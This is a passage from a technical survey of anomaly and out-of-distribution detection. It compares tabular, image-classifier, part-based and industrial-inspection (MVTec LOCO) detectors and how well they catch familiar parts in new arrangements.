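C(x) = ξ · p_anomaly(x) / ((1 − ξ) · p_normal(x)),

where ξ is the share of anomalies. A value above 1 means that a record with these values is more likely to be an anomaly than a normal record. The errors that remain under this rule are unavoidable. Without such a benchmark, nobody can say how much of the gap between kNN's 89.5% and a perfect score is the detector's fault.

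The normal records are simulated too, so the test omits any relation that the vine copula fails to capture, and an exact rule such as a barcode's check digit would probably hold only approximately. To check realism, Steinbuss and Böhm trained classifiers to separate outliers from normal records, once with real normal records and once with simulated ones, and tested both on real data. The median loss in performance from using simulated records was close to zero for their best simulation model, a mixture of normal distributions, and the vine copula did almost as well. This suggests that the simulated data have a realistic overall shape, but a classifier can do well without depending on every relation between features.

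Other recipes break the relations between features more forcefully. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which trains a general-purpose outlier detector on synthetic tables, replaces the rank u of some features by 1 − u, or shuffles a record's ranks among its features. Inverting one rank can break a relation severely, as when (2, 2) becomes (2, −2). But inverting the rank of a value near the median hardly changes it, and swapping the ranks of two strongly correlated features also changes little, so some of these records can look normal too.

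In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue that the real, labeled outliers in ADBench's original datasets are mostly global outliers that resemble random noise across many features. They infer this from the success of kNN and two newer methods that rest on similar assumptions. Their criticism doesn't cover the simulated dependency anomalies, but it makes high scores on the standard datasets weak evidence that a method can detect new combinations of features.

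### Irrelevant features and repeated errors

Distances add up differences over all features, including those unrelated to the broken relation. When features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, each irrelevant feature adds 2 on average to the squared distance between two records. One hundred such features add about 200, with a standard deviation of about 28. The point (2, −2) has a squared distance of only 8 from the line on which the two features are equal, which is too small to distinguish from that variation.

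Irrelevant features weaken the Mahalanobis distance less if the covariance matrix is accurate, because it raises the broken relation's contribution to the squared distance from 8 to 80. With 100 irrelevant features, the point's average squared distance is 180, still well above the 99% cut-off of about 138. With 1,000, the average is 1,080, below the cut-off of about 1,109, so the monitor usually misses the point. Predicting one feature from the rest can avoid the problem, provided the predictor learns to ignore the irrelevant ones.

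Han and colleagues added random features, up to half the original number, and found that detectors trained without labels lost up to 10% of their performance. When Kar and colleagues reran the test, the added features lowered kNN's average AUROC over all four kinds of anomaly from 91.0% to 87.2% and COF's from 81.5% to 77.0%, while HBOS stayed at about 85%. These averages don't show how much of the loss came from anomalies that break the relations between features.

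Neighbour methods also fail when an error repeats in the training data. If a ward's scales reported pounds for a month before anyone noticed, the next record in pounds will have many close neighbours. In the rerun, AUROC on anomalies that formed tight clusters was 83.5% for kNN and 44.7% for LOF, which is worse than chance. HBOS reached 97.0% because the clusters lay far from the normal range. Han and colleagues found that repeating each anomaly six times lowered the performance of detectors trained without labels by a median of 16%. A monitor built on neighbours therefore needs cleaned reference data, and someone should review new records before adding them.

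Searching for neighbours can also be slow. In Kar and colleagues' test on 284,807 credit card transactions, kNN took about 17 minutes, HBOS took just over one second, and COF ran out of memory.

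## Image detectors: whole-image scores and part-based scores

The pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is a poor measure of how different they are, because moving a mug slightly to the left changes thousands of pixel values. Image detectors therefore use numbers that a neural network computes from the image, and most reduce the whole image to one score. Because the network processes all the parts together, this score could in principle react to a mug whose handle is on the inside, but only if the handle's position affects the numbers that go into the score.

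### Scores from the whole image

An image classifier first turns the image into an *embedding* z, a list of several hundred or several thousand activations. Its last layer then computes a weighted sum of these activations for each class k. The result is the class's *logit*, ℓₖ = wₖ · z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

Three common scores use these numbers. The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest pₖ, the *maximum logit* is the largest ℓₖ, and the *energy score* is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). (Some papers reverse its sign.) A low value marks an image as unusual. Suppose the logits for mug, bucket and teapot are 9, 3 and 1 for one image, and 3, −3 and −5 for another. The maximum softmax probability is 99.7% for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The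 maximum logit and the energy score both fall from about 9 to about 3, so both reflect the second image's weaker evidence for every class.

Other detectors measure distances between embeddings. The Mahalanobis detector computes a mean embedding for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scores an image by its distance to the nearest class mean. ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the logits with the part of the embedding that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

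CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, embeds images and text in the same space, so a program can measure how similar a photograph is to the words "a photo of a mug". *Maximum concept matching* applies softmax to an image's similarities with all the class names and takes the highest probability as the score. An operator can therefore define the familiar classes by naming them.

All these scores are calculated from the embedding, so two images with the same embedding always get the same score.

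### What the embedding leaves out

Many networks produce the embedding by averaging activations over all positions in the image. If the activations at each position described only the part there, the embedding would be a list of parts, and moving the handle would not change it. Each logit would be a sum of single-part scores, so the detector would be a per-feature monitor even though its input is the whole image.

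Real networks are less extreme. The activations at one position usually depend on a large region around it, so they can encode that a handle adjoins the outer wall of a mug. But training preserves this information only as far as it helps separate the classes. A network can distinguish mugs from dogs by recognising handles and rims wherever they are. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) add in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that designers build networks to keep their predictions the same when an image changes in ways that don't affect its label, such as a shift to one side.

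In their clearest demonstration, they trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because nothing in training had required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance.

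To estimate how much information is missing in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both ordinary and unusual images. A real detector can't be trained this way, because its designer doesn't know the unusual images in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. With the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the error (100% minus the AUROC) was still over 5%. A linear classifier only approximates the best possible detector, and a curved boundary might separate the groups somewhat better.

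Even when the embedding contains the relevant information, that information can be hard to use. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best revealed the unusual images, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others. This is the problem of irrelevant features again, in a space with hundreds of unlabeled dimensions.

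Logit-based scores also work poorly on scenes with several objects. Some photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, show objects from more than one class, and classifiers are less certain about them. Although these photographs are ordinary data, logit scores distinguished them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. A low score may therefore mean only that the picture contains more than one familiar object.

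Li and colleagues tested new classes and textures rather than familiar parts in new arrangements. Repeating their linear-classifier test with misplaced parts would show how much information about arrangement each network retains.

### The familiarity hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that classifier scores detect new kinds of object mainly because familiar features are absent, rather than because the network responds to new ones. One piece of evidence comes from a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Images from those six classes averaged about ten activations above 1, while images from the other four averaged about six. The largest logit tends to be lower when there are fewer active features to add up.

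Dietterich and Guyer checked whether the missing features belonged to the objects. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and tested it on seven others, including cats and buses. They then blurred the object in each image, left the background sharp and recorded how every activation changed. If blurring weakened an activation that normally raises the logit, they counted the drop as a sign that part of the object was present.

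In the new-class image with the lowest maximum logit, these presence features contributed 6.2 points less to the logit than they do on average for known objects. All the other features together contributed 1.3 points less. Across 857 images of new classes, presence features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because a logit gives weight to the features that matter for its class, while the distance uses the same weighting for all classes. On five test sets, the maximum logit reached AUROCs of 73% to 88%, compared with 45% to 63% for the Mahalanobis distance. Another prediction was that hidden objects would cause false alarms. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 67% to 54%, because a known object with few visible features resembles a new one.

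The third prediction was that training on more classes would help, since the network would learn more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a set of ten raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%. This might also help detect new arrangements if the added classes differed only in how their parts fit together, but the experiment included no such classes.

The hypothesis suggests that new combinations are particularly hard to detect. A mug with its handle on the inside still has a rim, a body, a base and a handle. If the features for those parts are active, the mug logit stays high and the detector doesn't flag the image. A normal mug half hidden behind a book may get a lower score. Detection should be easier if the network has features that respond to a handle *in its usual place*, since these would be less active when the handle moves. How much the score drops then depends on how many such features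 the network has learned.

Dietterich and Guyer describe a related failure, in which a picture contains a familiar object next to a new one. The familiar object keeps the maximum logit high, so the detector misses the new one. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately. This would help detect an unknown object, but not two known objects that never occur together, because each is familiar by itself.

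Models also tend to mistake new classes for the training classes they closely resemble, and to do so with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this known problem the "familiarity trap".

### Locating parts and matching their arrangement

Some detectors score small patches of the image instead of the whole. They are more sensitive to local details, such as an unusual texture, but a detector that scores each patch independently cannot tell whether the patches fit together. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) makes this point and proposes CoOD, a method that finds an object's parts and then checks both their appearance and their arrangement.

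CoOD first has ChatGPT-4o list the parts of each class, usually four to six. The arrangement of the parts matters because different classes can have the same ones. In the published list, "cup", "bucket" and "frying pan" each have a rim, body, handle and base. Liu and colleagues instruct the language model to leave out words such as "left" and "top", citing earlier research that CLIP is insensitive to them. That insensitivity is also a reason to doubt that a whole-image CLIP score would change when a part is misplaced.

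CoOD then locates the parts. It computes a map of the image regions that most affect CLIP's match with the class name, and enlarges the image around the object. It makes a similar map for each part name, weighing the parts and the background against each other in each region to reduce overlap between the maps. For each part, it then blurs the rest of the image and computes an embedding that gives extra weight to the part's region.

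The first score, for appearance, is

max over classes y of P(y | image) × average over parts p of P(p | region of p).

P(y | image) is the usual whole-image probability from CLIP, and the second factor measures how well each region matches the name of its part. A bucket-shaped object whose body has the wrong texture gets a lower score. A normal handle in the wrong place can still match the word "handle", so this score alone may not reveal the misplacement.

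The second score compares arrangements. CoOD selects four points in each part and matches them one to one with points in a reference image, pairing those whose embeddings are most alike. The reference images are a varied 1% of the training set. The program then looks for an affine transformation, a combination of shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting, that moves the object's points as close as possible to their partners. If r is the distance that remains between two matched points and s is the similarity of their embeddings, the score is the average of

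exp(−r²) × s

for the reference image that fits best. A perfectly aligned point contributes its full similarity, and one that misses by one unit contributes 37% of it. The final result is the appearance score plus α times the arrangement score, where α is a weight that the designer chooses.

The transformation lets CoOD accept a mug that is tilted or farther from the camera, but it also limits what the method can detect. An upside-down mug fits perfectly after a rotation, and an unrestricted affine transformation can turn an object into its mirror image. Such a transformation can also fit almost any arrangement of three points exactly, so the distances left after fitting are informative only with at least four points.

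Another limitation is that the arrangement score takes the best match over all classes. A cup whose handle arches over the top has its parts arranged like a bucket's, so it may score high by matching a bucket. For animals and other objects that bend, the reference images must also include a similar pose.

### A test with misplaced parts

Liu and colleagues built two tests for new arrangements. For the first, they used the image generator FLUX.2-9B to make pictures of "a surreal industrial design prototype" with one part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. They made the ordinary images with the same generator, wording and random seed but asked for the normal position. They then removed pictures in which a part's appearance had changed substantially or the object as a whole no longer made sense.

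The second test uses groups of existing ImageNet classes that share parts. One group contains the tandem bicycle, tricycle, unicycle and mountain bike, and another contains the barber chair, folding chair and rocking chair. Each class in a group serves in turn as the familiar one, and the others count as unusual.

The table's "missed" columns show the share of unusual images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to give a 5% false alarm rate. A detector that guessed at random would miss 95%. CoOD-F is a faster version of CoOD that compares part names with the whole image, without locating the parts or checking their arrangement.

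| Detector | AUROC, misplaced parts | Missed | AUROC, regrouped classes | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP concept matching | 54.5% | 95.5% | 68.8% | 78.0% |
| Energy | 59.1% | 93.8% | 65.5% | 82.1% |
| Maximum logit | 59.6% | 92.0% | 68.3% | 78.7% |
| ViM | 76.3% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 89.3% |
| CoOD-F | 81.1% | 58.0% | 64.6% | 83.4% |
| CoOD | 94.2% | 46.4% | 75.4% | 66.7% |

The first three detectors miss nearly every misplaced part, as we would expect from the familiarity hypothesis. CoOD is clearly better, but its AUROC makes it look more reliable than it would be in use. At a 5% false alarm rate, it misses 46.4% of the misplaced parts, only 9 points fewer than ViM, although its AUROC is 18 points higher. If 10 objects in 1,000 had a misplaced part, CoOD would flag about 5 of them along with about 50 ordinary objects.

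ViM and CoOD-F do much better than the logit scores, although neither method matches arrangements. The embedding may contain some information about arrangement that the logits don't capture. Alternatively, the detectors may be responding to flaws in the generated pictures, because the generator may draw a part less cleanly when it puts it somewhere impossible. Using the same seed and wording rules out a general difference in style but not a flaw around the moved part. Photographs of real objects assembled wrongly would help decide between these explanations.

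The regrouped classes don't rely on the generator, but as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, they differ in more than how their parts are arranged. A wooden spoon differs from a ladle in material as well as shape, and a unicycle has fewer wheels than a tricycle. CoOD has a smaller lead on this test, 5 points over the best competing method that uses no extra text describing unusual classes. ViM, the best of the older methods on misplaced parts, does little better than chance.

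Liu and colleagues designed both CoOD and the two tests, so its advantage still needs an independent check. They also focused on detectors that use CLIP, and an ordinary classifier's logits might do better or worse. The extra steps make CoOD much slower. On one computer, it processed at most about 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for concept matching and 85 for CoOD-F.

### Objects that occur together

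An image can also be unusual because of the combination of objects it contains, even if each object is intact. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) presents OCO, a method that looks up such combinations. It uses *slot attention*, in which a fixed number of "slots" compete for regions of the image so that each slot ideally holds one object or part. A classifier then labels the content of each slot. If two slots contain "dog" and one contains "cat", the pattern is {dog: 2, cat: 1}.

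OCO stores every pattern with at least two classes that occurred in training. It then checks whether a new image's pattern is in this collection, which amounts to a support count with a threshold of 1. The match must be exact, so {dog: 1, cat: 2} does not match {dog: 2, cat: 1}, even though both contain a dog and a cat. With 1,000 classes and three slots, about 167 million patterns are possible. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so the collection must lack nearly all of the possible patterns.

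An unseen pattern does not trigger an alarm in OCO. It only determines which confidence formula the program uses, and a low result counts as unusual. If all slots agree on one class, the score is the whole-image confidence times the highest confidence of any slot. If the pattern is unseen, the score is just the highest slot confidence. For a known pattern of two classes with confidences p and q, the published formula simplifies to

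1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose the slots identify a camel with 90% confidence and a penguin with 80%. If camels and penguins occurred together in training, the score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. If they never did, it is 0.90. The new combination lowers the score by only 0.08, and identifying the camel with 99% confidence instead of 90% would offset that. The detector therefore rates an unseen combination as more familiar when the two objects are clearer.

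This makes more sense for detecting new classes, the task on which Dai and colleagues tested the method. A network that has never learned an object assigns the object's parts to the nearest classes it knows, and those guesses may form an odd pattern. In a test with 200 familiar classes, 54.9% of ordinary images had a known pattern, while 67.9% of images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, had an unseen one. The unseen patterns in the iNaturalist images are a symptom of unfamiliar content, whereas a photograph of a camel beside a penguin shows familiar objects in a new combination.

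On standard benchmarks of new classes, OCO had a higher AUROC than OODD, a recent competing method, by 2.1 points with one underlying network and 0.7 points with another. When the ordinary images also included blurred, redrawn or otherwise altered versions, the lead grew to about 3.5 points with both networks. Neither test measures how well OCO detects new combinations of known objects. A suitable test would use clear pictures of known objects that never occurred together in training, and would report how often the lookup is right as well as the final score.

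### Rules about recognised concepts

Designers can sometimes write down which combinations are normal instead of having a detector learn them from examples. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier do this for German traffic signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*. One network identifies the type of sign, a second its colour and a third its shape. A program then checks the three predictions against rules taken from traffic regulations, such as that a stop sign must be a red octagon.

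The 43 sign types and the possible colours and shapes give 1,720 combinations, but the rules permit only 43, one for each type. An image that breaks a rule gets the highest outlier score. Otherwise, the score is a weighted sum of the three networks' uncertainties, so the method can still flag an image that happens to form a permitted combination.

A blue stop sign would break the rules if all three networks classified it correctly. They might not, because the shape network was trained on octagons only in red signs and may partly rely on the colour. Kirchheim and colleagues chose a separate network for each property because this reduces the risk that one mistake affects all three outputs. But separate networks can still learn the same shortcut from the same pictures. Training the shape network on recoloured signs could prevent this.

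The rules also miss many mistakes. There are only 40 combinations of colour and shape for 43 types of sign, so some types must share one. The signs for speed limits of 30 and 50, for example, are both round with a red border. If the first network confuses them, the three answers are still consistent.

In tests averaged over ten training runs, the rule-based method was significantly better than the other detectors at separating traffic signs from unrelated images, such as textures and indoor scenes. Averaging the uncertainties of the three networks without the rules already beat most of the other detectors, and adding the rules improved the results further. The tests did not include signs with the wrong colour or shape, the cases the rules describe most directly.

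The second test used 16 kinds of primate. Its rules came from a biological hierarchy in which a gibbon is a lesser ape, a lesser ape is an ape, and an ape is not a monkey. One network chose among the 16 kinds, and seven others each decided whether the animal belonged to a larger group. Of the 2,048 possible combinations of answers, only 16 were consistent with the rules. The method did better than chance but often worse than competing methods.

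Errors by the eight networks explain much of this. If each were right 98% of the time and their errors were independent, at least one would be wrong on 15% of ordinary images. A single wrong answer about a group always breaks a rule. Kirchheim and colleagues prove that adding a concept can only lower the chance that all the answers are correct, and that adding a rule can never make a rejected combination acceptable. A system with too many concepts and rules therefore rejects nearly everything.

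Some of these false alarms were still useful as warnings of a wrong answer. The main network had misclassified 46.8% of the ordinary primate images that the method rejected, compared with 18.6% of ordinary images overall.

An operator can read and change rules without retraining a network. Rules can also permit a valid combination that was missing from the training data, which a support count would flag. But someone has to know the rules, which for signs come from traffic law. A list of everything that may appear together on a street would be much longer, which is one reason to try language models for driving scenes.

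### Training on artificial new pairs

In attribute–object recognition, models learn from labeled pairs such as "young cat" and "wet dog", then must name both familiar pairs and unseen ones such as "wet cat". *Seeing the Unseen*, by Jing, Liu and colleagues, describes COMO, a method that first estimates whether a picture shows a familiar pair and then adjusts how it chooses the name.

COMO contains two classifiers built on CLIP. The pair classifier compares the image with whole phrases, such as "a photo of wet dog". The separate classifier scores the attribute and the object individually and adds the scores. The pair classifier can learn that wetness looks different on a dog than on the ground, but only from pairs in the training data. The separate classifier can combine any attribute with any object, but it doesn't account for how one changes the appearance of the other.

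Jing and colleagues train the pair classifier on artificial examples of unseen pairs. To represent "wet cat", they add the attribute embedding from a picture of wet ground to the object embedding from a picture of a young cat. They train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the familiar pairs when it receives such a sum. It should then give low scores to real pictures of unseen pairs too.

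For a new image, COMO takes the highest logit among the familiar pairs. If this is at or below a threshold, it treats the pair as unseen. The final score for every candidate name is

λ × separate score + (1 − λ) × pair score,

with one value of λ for images judged familiar and another for those judged unseen. Jing and colleagues choose the threshold and both weights using validation images that include unseen pairs. A monitor's designer may have no such images, since collecting them means knowing some of the new combinations in advance.

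Adding artificial outliers to training often works poorly for new classes, because nobody can list everything a camera might encounter. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and a third category for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third. It assigned bottles and cans to the third category but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the two familiar classes. For unseen pairs of known attributes and objects, the designer can list the possible pairs, so the artificial examples are more likely to resemble the real ones.

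Adding two embeddings assumes that "wet" contributes the same thing to every object, but wetness makes a cat's fur clump and makes the ground reflect light. COMO also uses word statistics to leave pairs that seem infeasible out of training. This saves effort when the aim is to name ordinary photographs, but the excluded pairs include some of the strangest combinations, which a safety monitor might need to flag.

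Training a classifier to be uncertain about new inputs can also make it less accurate. Li and colleagues found that training on outliers lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes. COMO can limit this loss by giving more weight to the separate classifier when a pair seems new. Jing and colleagues report that the complete method is effective on three datasets, both when the possible pairs are known and when any attribute may go with any object. That result measures how well the system names pairs, so it does not give the recall or false alarm rate of its "unseen" decision.

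## Factory inspection: normal parts in wrong arrangements

Generated pictures of misplaced parts may be detectable by their drawing flaws. Factory inspection offers a cleaner test because it uses photographs of real products that were assembled wrongly. The standard collection is MVTec LOCO, which the machine-vision company MVTec Software released in 2022. It divides defects into structural and logical anomalies. A *structural anomaly* is a local pattern that no normal product has, such as a scratch or a bent pushpin. A *logical anomaly* consists of normal parts in a wrong number, place or pairing.

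The dataset has 3,644 images of five products, each with its own rules:

| Product | Some of its rules | A logical anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast box | Two tangerines and a nectarine on the left, fixed proportions of dry food on the right | Too many banana chips and almonds |
| Screw bag | Two washers, two nuts, one long screw, one short screw | Two long screws and no short one |
| Pushpins | One pin in each compartment | An empty compartment |
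| Splicing connectors | One cable, whose colour matches the number of clamps | A cable of the wrong colour |
| Juice bottle | A fruit icon that matches the liquid | Orange juice with a cherry label |

Developers train their models on 1,772 normal images and adjust the models' settings on another 304. The remaining 1,568 images are for testing and include 89 types of defect. Researchers compute one AUROC for logical anomalies and another for structural anomalies, comparing each group with the same normal test images.

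Some logical anomalies are new combinations only at the level of small image regions. Bags in the training data always held two nuts, so a bag with three gives a new value in a program that counts parts, and a range check would catch it. Orange juice with a cherry label is still a new combination even for that program, because the liquid and the label are both common in training. Most published tables average over all of a product's logical anomalies, so they don't show how well a detector handles wrong pairings.

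### Why a memory of normal patches is not enough

PatchCore, a widely used detector from 2022, divides an image into small patches and computes features for each with a pretrained network. It stores a representative selection of patches from normal images. The version in Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, measures each patch's distance to the nearest stored patch,

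d(r) = min over stored patches m of ‖f_r − m‖,

where f_r holds the features of patch r. The image's score is the average of d(r) over the 1% of patches with the largest distances.

Suppose a box should hold one nut and one washer, in either order, and each part fills one patch of the image. The network maps a nut to features near (1, 0) and a washer to features near (0, 1), with normal variation of up to 0.1. In an image of a box with two nuts, both patches lie close to a stored nut patch, so the box scores about the same as a correct one. A scratched nut at (1, 0.6) lies at least 0.5 from every stored patch, so it triggers an alarm.

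PatchCore never compares an image's patches with one another, so it is a per-feature monitor whose features are patches. Any image assembled entirely from stored patches scores zero.

Real patches are less isolated than this, because a patch's features also depend on its surroundings. A detector can score two pushpins in one compartment as unusual if its features cover both at once. PatchCore's AUROC on logical anomalies is therefore above chance, but the published figures vary. Li and colleagues list 79.7%, while *EviRef* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists 68.4%. The lower average includes 83.7% for juice bottles and 55.3% for screw bags, whose parts can lie almost anywhere.

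### Networks that see the whole image

GCAD, which MVTec's researchers introduced together with the dataset, adds a global branch to a local detector. The local branch learns to reproduce the features that a pretrained network computes for normal patches, and large errors indicate unfamiliar textures. The global branch first compresses the whole image into 32 numbers, which can retain regularities that normal images share but leave little room for exceptions. Another network, without this bottleneck, learns to reproduce the global branch's output. The two outputs match on normal images and tend to differ when the arrangement breaks a rule.

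GCAD's AUROC on logical anomalies averaged 86.0% but was only 56.0% on screw bags. EfficientAD, a later detector that also combines a local branch with a compressed view of the whole image, reached 86.8%. Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj (2025) observe in *SALAD* that such methods struggle with products that have no constant layout.

A surplus screw also has no definite location, since any screw in the bag could be the extra one. *PUAD* (2024) calls such defects "unpicturable" and shows that EfficientAD's maps of suspicious regions often miss them. PUAD averages the features over the whole image and measures the average's Mahalanobis distance from those of normal images. Its AUROC on logical anomalies is 92.0%. But averaging discards the positions of the parts, so the right parts in the wrong places can still pass.

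### Histograms over a set of patches

Cohen, Tzachor and Hoshen (2023), in *Set Features for Fine-grained Anomaly Detection*, keep more than the average. Their method, SINBAD, describes an image by how its patch features are distributed. It projects the features onto many random directions and records what share of the patches falls below each of several thresholds. For a direction u and a threshold θ, the new feature is

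φ(x) = (number of patches with u · f_r ≤ θ) / (number of patches).

In the box example, the direction u = (1, 0) gives about 1 for a nut and 0 for a washer. With θ = 0.5, φ is 0.5 for a correct box, 0 for two nuts and 1 for two washers. The wrong combination of patches now gives an extreme value of a single feature, like the difference between two thermometer readings in the earlier example. The detector then compares the full list of these shares with the lists from normal images.

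Most of a real image is background, which weakens the signal. If 98 of 100 patches show an empty tray with features near (0, 0), φ is 0.99 for the correct box and 0.98 for the box with two nuts. Normal variation in the apparent size of the parts can hide a difference that small. Swapping the nut and the washer does not change φ, because the formula does not include the positions of the patches.

SINBAD raised the logical AUROC to 91.2% on average and 81.1% on screw bags. Its structural AUROC was 85.5%, well below EfficientAD's 94.7%. A small scratch affects few patches, so it barely changes the overall distribution of patches.

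### Finding and counting the parts

A segmentation network labels each pixel with the part it belongs to, so a detector can measure the area of each part instead of inferring it from hundreds of patch statistics. *CSAD* (2024) records the share of the image that each kind of part occupies and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the shares in normal images. An image with two nuts instead of a nut and a washer has twice the usual nut area and no washer area.

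Plugging a cable into the wrong socket doesn't change the share of the image that each type of part occupies. CSAD therefore also divides the image into a grid and records the shares in each cell. Moving the cable changes the shares in several cells. Turning the whole product changes them too, so the detector needs a fixed viewpoint.

The segmentation network has to learn what the parts are. For this, PSAD (2024) uses a few images in which people outlined the parts by hand. Its logical AUROC is 98.1% overall and 99.3% on screw bags. CSAD needs no hand-drawn outlines, but Fučka and colleagues point out that someone must adjust its settings for each product.

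SALAD, their own method, removes that step by labeling parts automatically. A general segmentation program proposes precise outlines, and SALAD groups them by kind of part, using clusters of features from a pretrained network. A smaller network learns from these labels. SALAD then creates artificial anomalies by erasing parts from the labeled maps or inserting parts from other images. One network learns to restore the normal map, and another learns to find the differences between the damaged and restored maps. The artificial anomalies include normal-looking parts in wrong arrangements, which adding strange textures to images doesn't produce.

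Li and colleagues avoid training altogether. They give SAM3, a segmentation model that accepts words, names such as "screw", "nut" and "washer", and count the objects it finds. To allow for unreliable counts, they score each deviation as

w × |c − μ| / σ,

where c is the count in the new image, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in normal images, and w is smaller for counts that normally vary a lot. Suppose normal bags always contain two nuts. The method sets σ to at least 0.3, and an extra nut adds about 2.6 to the score. If breakfast boxes contain 40 ± 20 visible flakes, ten extra flakes add only 0.1.

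Counting identical small objects remains difficult for SAM3. The complete method reached a logical AUROC of 99.4% on breakfast boxes but 77.2% on screw bags, where SINBAD scored higher. Li and colleagues found that choosing the best of their five scores for each image would bring the AUROC close to 100%, and they conclude that the main problem is how to combine the scores. But picking the best score requires knowing which images are defective, so the near-100% figure is an optimistic upper limit.

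*LogiCo* (Zhang, Xu and Zhou, 2026) combines part maps with a detector for fine texture. It also starts from part names and makes artificial anomalies by deleting, replacing, adding or partly erasing parts. One network reconstructs the arrangement, a second reconstructs local detail, and a third checks the part map for wrong quantities. The largest deviation determines the result.

Tests of the separate networks show why one kind of score is not enough. On its own, the network for local detail had an AUROC of 94.9% on structural anomalies and 75.3% on logical ones, while the full system reached 96.0% and 96.5%. Removing the quantity network reduced the AUROC on logical anomalies to 90.1%, so part of the improvement came from detecting wrong numbers of parts.

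### Checking rules in words

A vision–language model, which answers questions about an image in text, can check a product against written rules. LogicQA (2025) turns a description of the product into a checklist of questions. LogicAD (2025) has the model describe the image, translates the description into logical formulas and checks them for contradictions with a theorem prover. LogiCode (2024) has a language model write a program that checks the rules. *Interpretable Logical Anomaly Classification via Constraint Decomposition and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits each rule into small questions and trains a compact model to answer them, so the output also identifies the kind of violation.

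LogicQA reached a logical AUROC of 87.6% with three normal images per product, and LogicAD reached 86.0% with one. Both exceeded 98% on pushpins. LogicQA reached only 71.5% and LogicAD 83.8% on screw bags, where a correct rule about the number of washers is of little use if the model miscounts them.

These methods need few images of normal products because people give them a specification instead. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, note that LogicQA receives the rules that the dataset's creators wrote. LogicAD starts from a written description of a normal product, and LogiCode needs experts to extract the rules. *Logical Anomaly Detection using Large Language Models* goes furthest and proposes a task in which the detector receives only written rules and no example images.

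Efe and Temizel use written descriptions before deployment, to create training images. A language model describes 20 kinds of violation for each product, and an image editor applies them to normal photographs. People check the results with the help of a vision–language model. An ordinary classifier then learns to separate the edited images from the normal ones, so no language model has to run on the production line.

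Detecting wrong pairings requires an additional step. If all the juices form one normal class, the classifier may learn that every liquid and every icon is acceptable without learning which belong together. Efe and Temizel therefore cluster the normal images and give each cluster its own class. This raised the average AUROC from 92.9% to 94.9%. The gain came entirely from juice bottles and splicing connectors, the two products that the procedure splits.

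### Has the gap closed?

The table lists published AUROCs on MVTec LOCO. All the methods use normal images, so the fourth column lists only what else they need. *SAM-LAD* (2024) matches segmented objects with those in similar normal images, and LogSAD (2025) combines a memory of normal features with rules based on proposals from GPT-4V. A dash marks results from comparisons that cover only logical anomalies.

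| Method | Year | Main networks | Extra input | Logical | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 2022 | Wide ResNet-50 | None | 79.7% | 87.7% |
| GCAD | 2022 | Networks trained on ResNet-18 features | None | 86.0% | 80.7% |
| SINBAD | 2023 | Frozen pretrained network | None | 91.2% | 85.5% |
| EfficientAD | 2024 | Teacher, student and autoencoder | None | 86.8% | 94.7% |
| PUAD | 2024 | EfficientAD | None | 92.0% | 94.1% |
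| PSAD | 2024 | Fine-tuned segmentation network | Hand-labeled parts | 98.1% | 91.6% |
| CSAD | 2024 | Trained segmentation network | Settings for each product | 96.7% | 94.0% |
| SAM-LAD | 2024 | Segment Anything | None | 95.8% | 85.5% |
| SALAD | 2025 | EfficientAD, DINO, SAM-HQ | Artificial anomalies | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| LogSAD | 2025 | Pretrained networks, GPT-4V | Written rules | 89.3% | 91.6% |
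| LogicQA | 2025 | Vision–language model | Written rules | 87.6% | – |
| LogicAD | 2025 | Vision–language model | Written description | 86.0% | – |
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | DINOv2, Wide ResNet-50, SAM3 | Part names | 89.0% | 95.9% |
| EviRef | 2026 | Wide ResNet-50, CLIP, SAM-HQ | Part names | 90.2% | – |
| Efe and Temizel | 2026 | ConvNeXt-L | Description, checked artificial anomalies | 94.9% | – |
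| LogiCo | 2026 | DINOv3 | Part names, artificial anomalies | 96.5% | 96.0% |

SALAD's structural figure follows from its reported logical score and overall average, and LogSAD's comes from a rerun by Zhang and colleagues.

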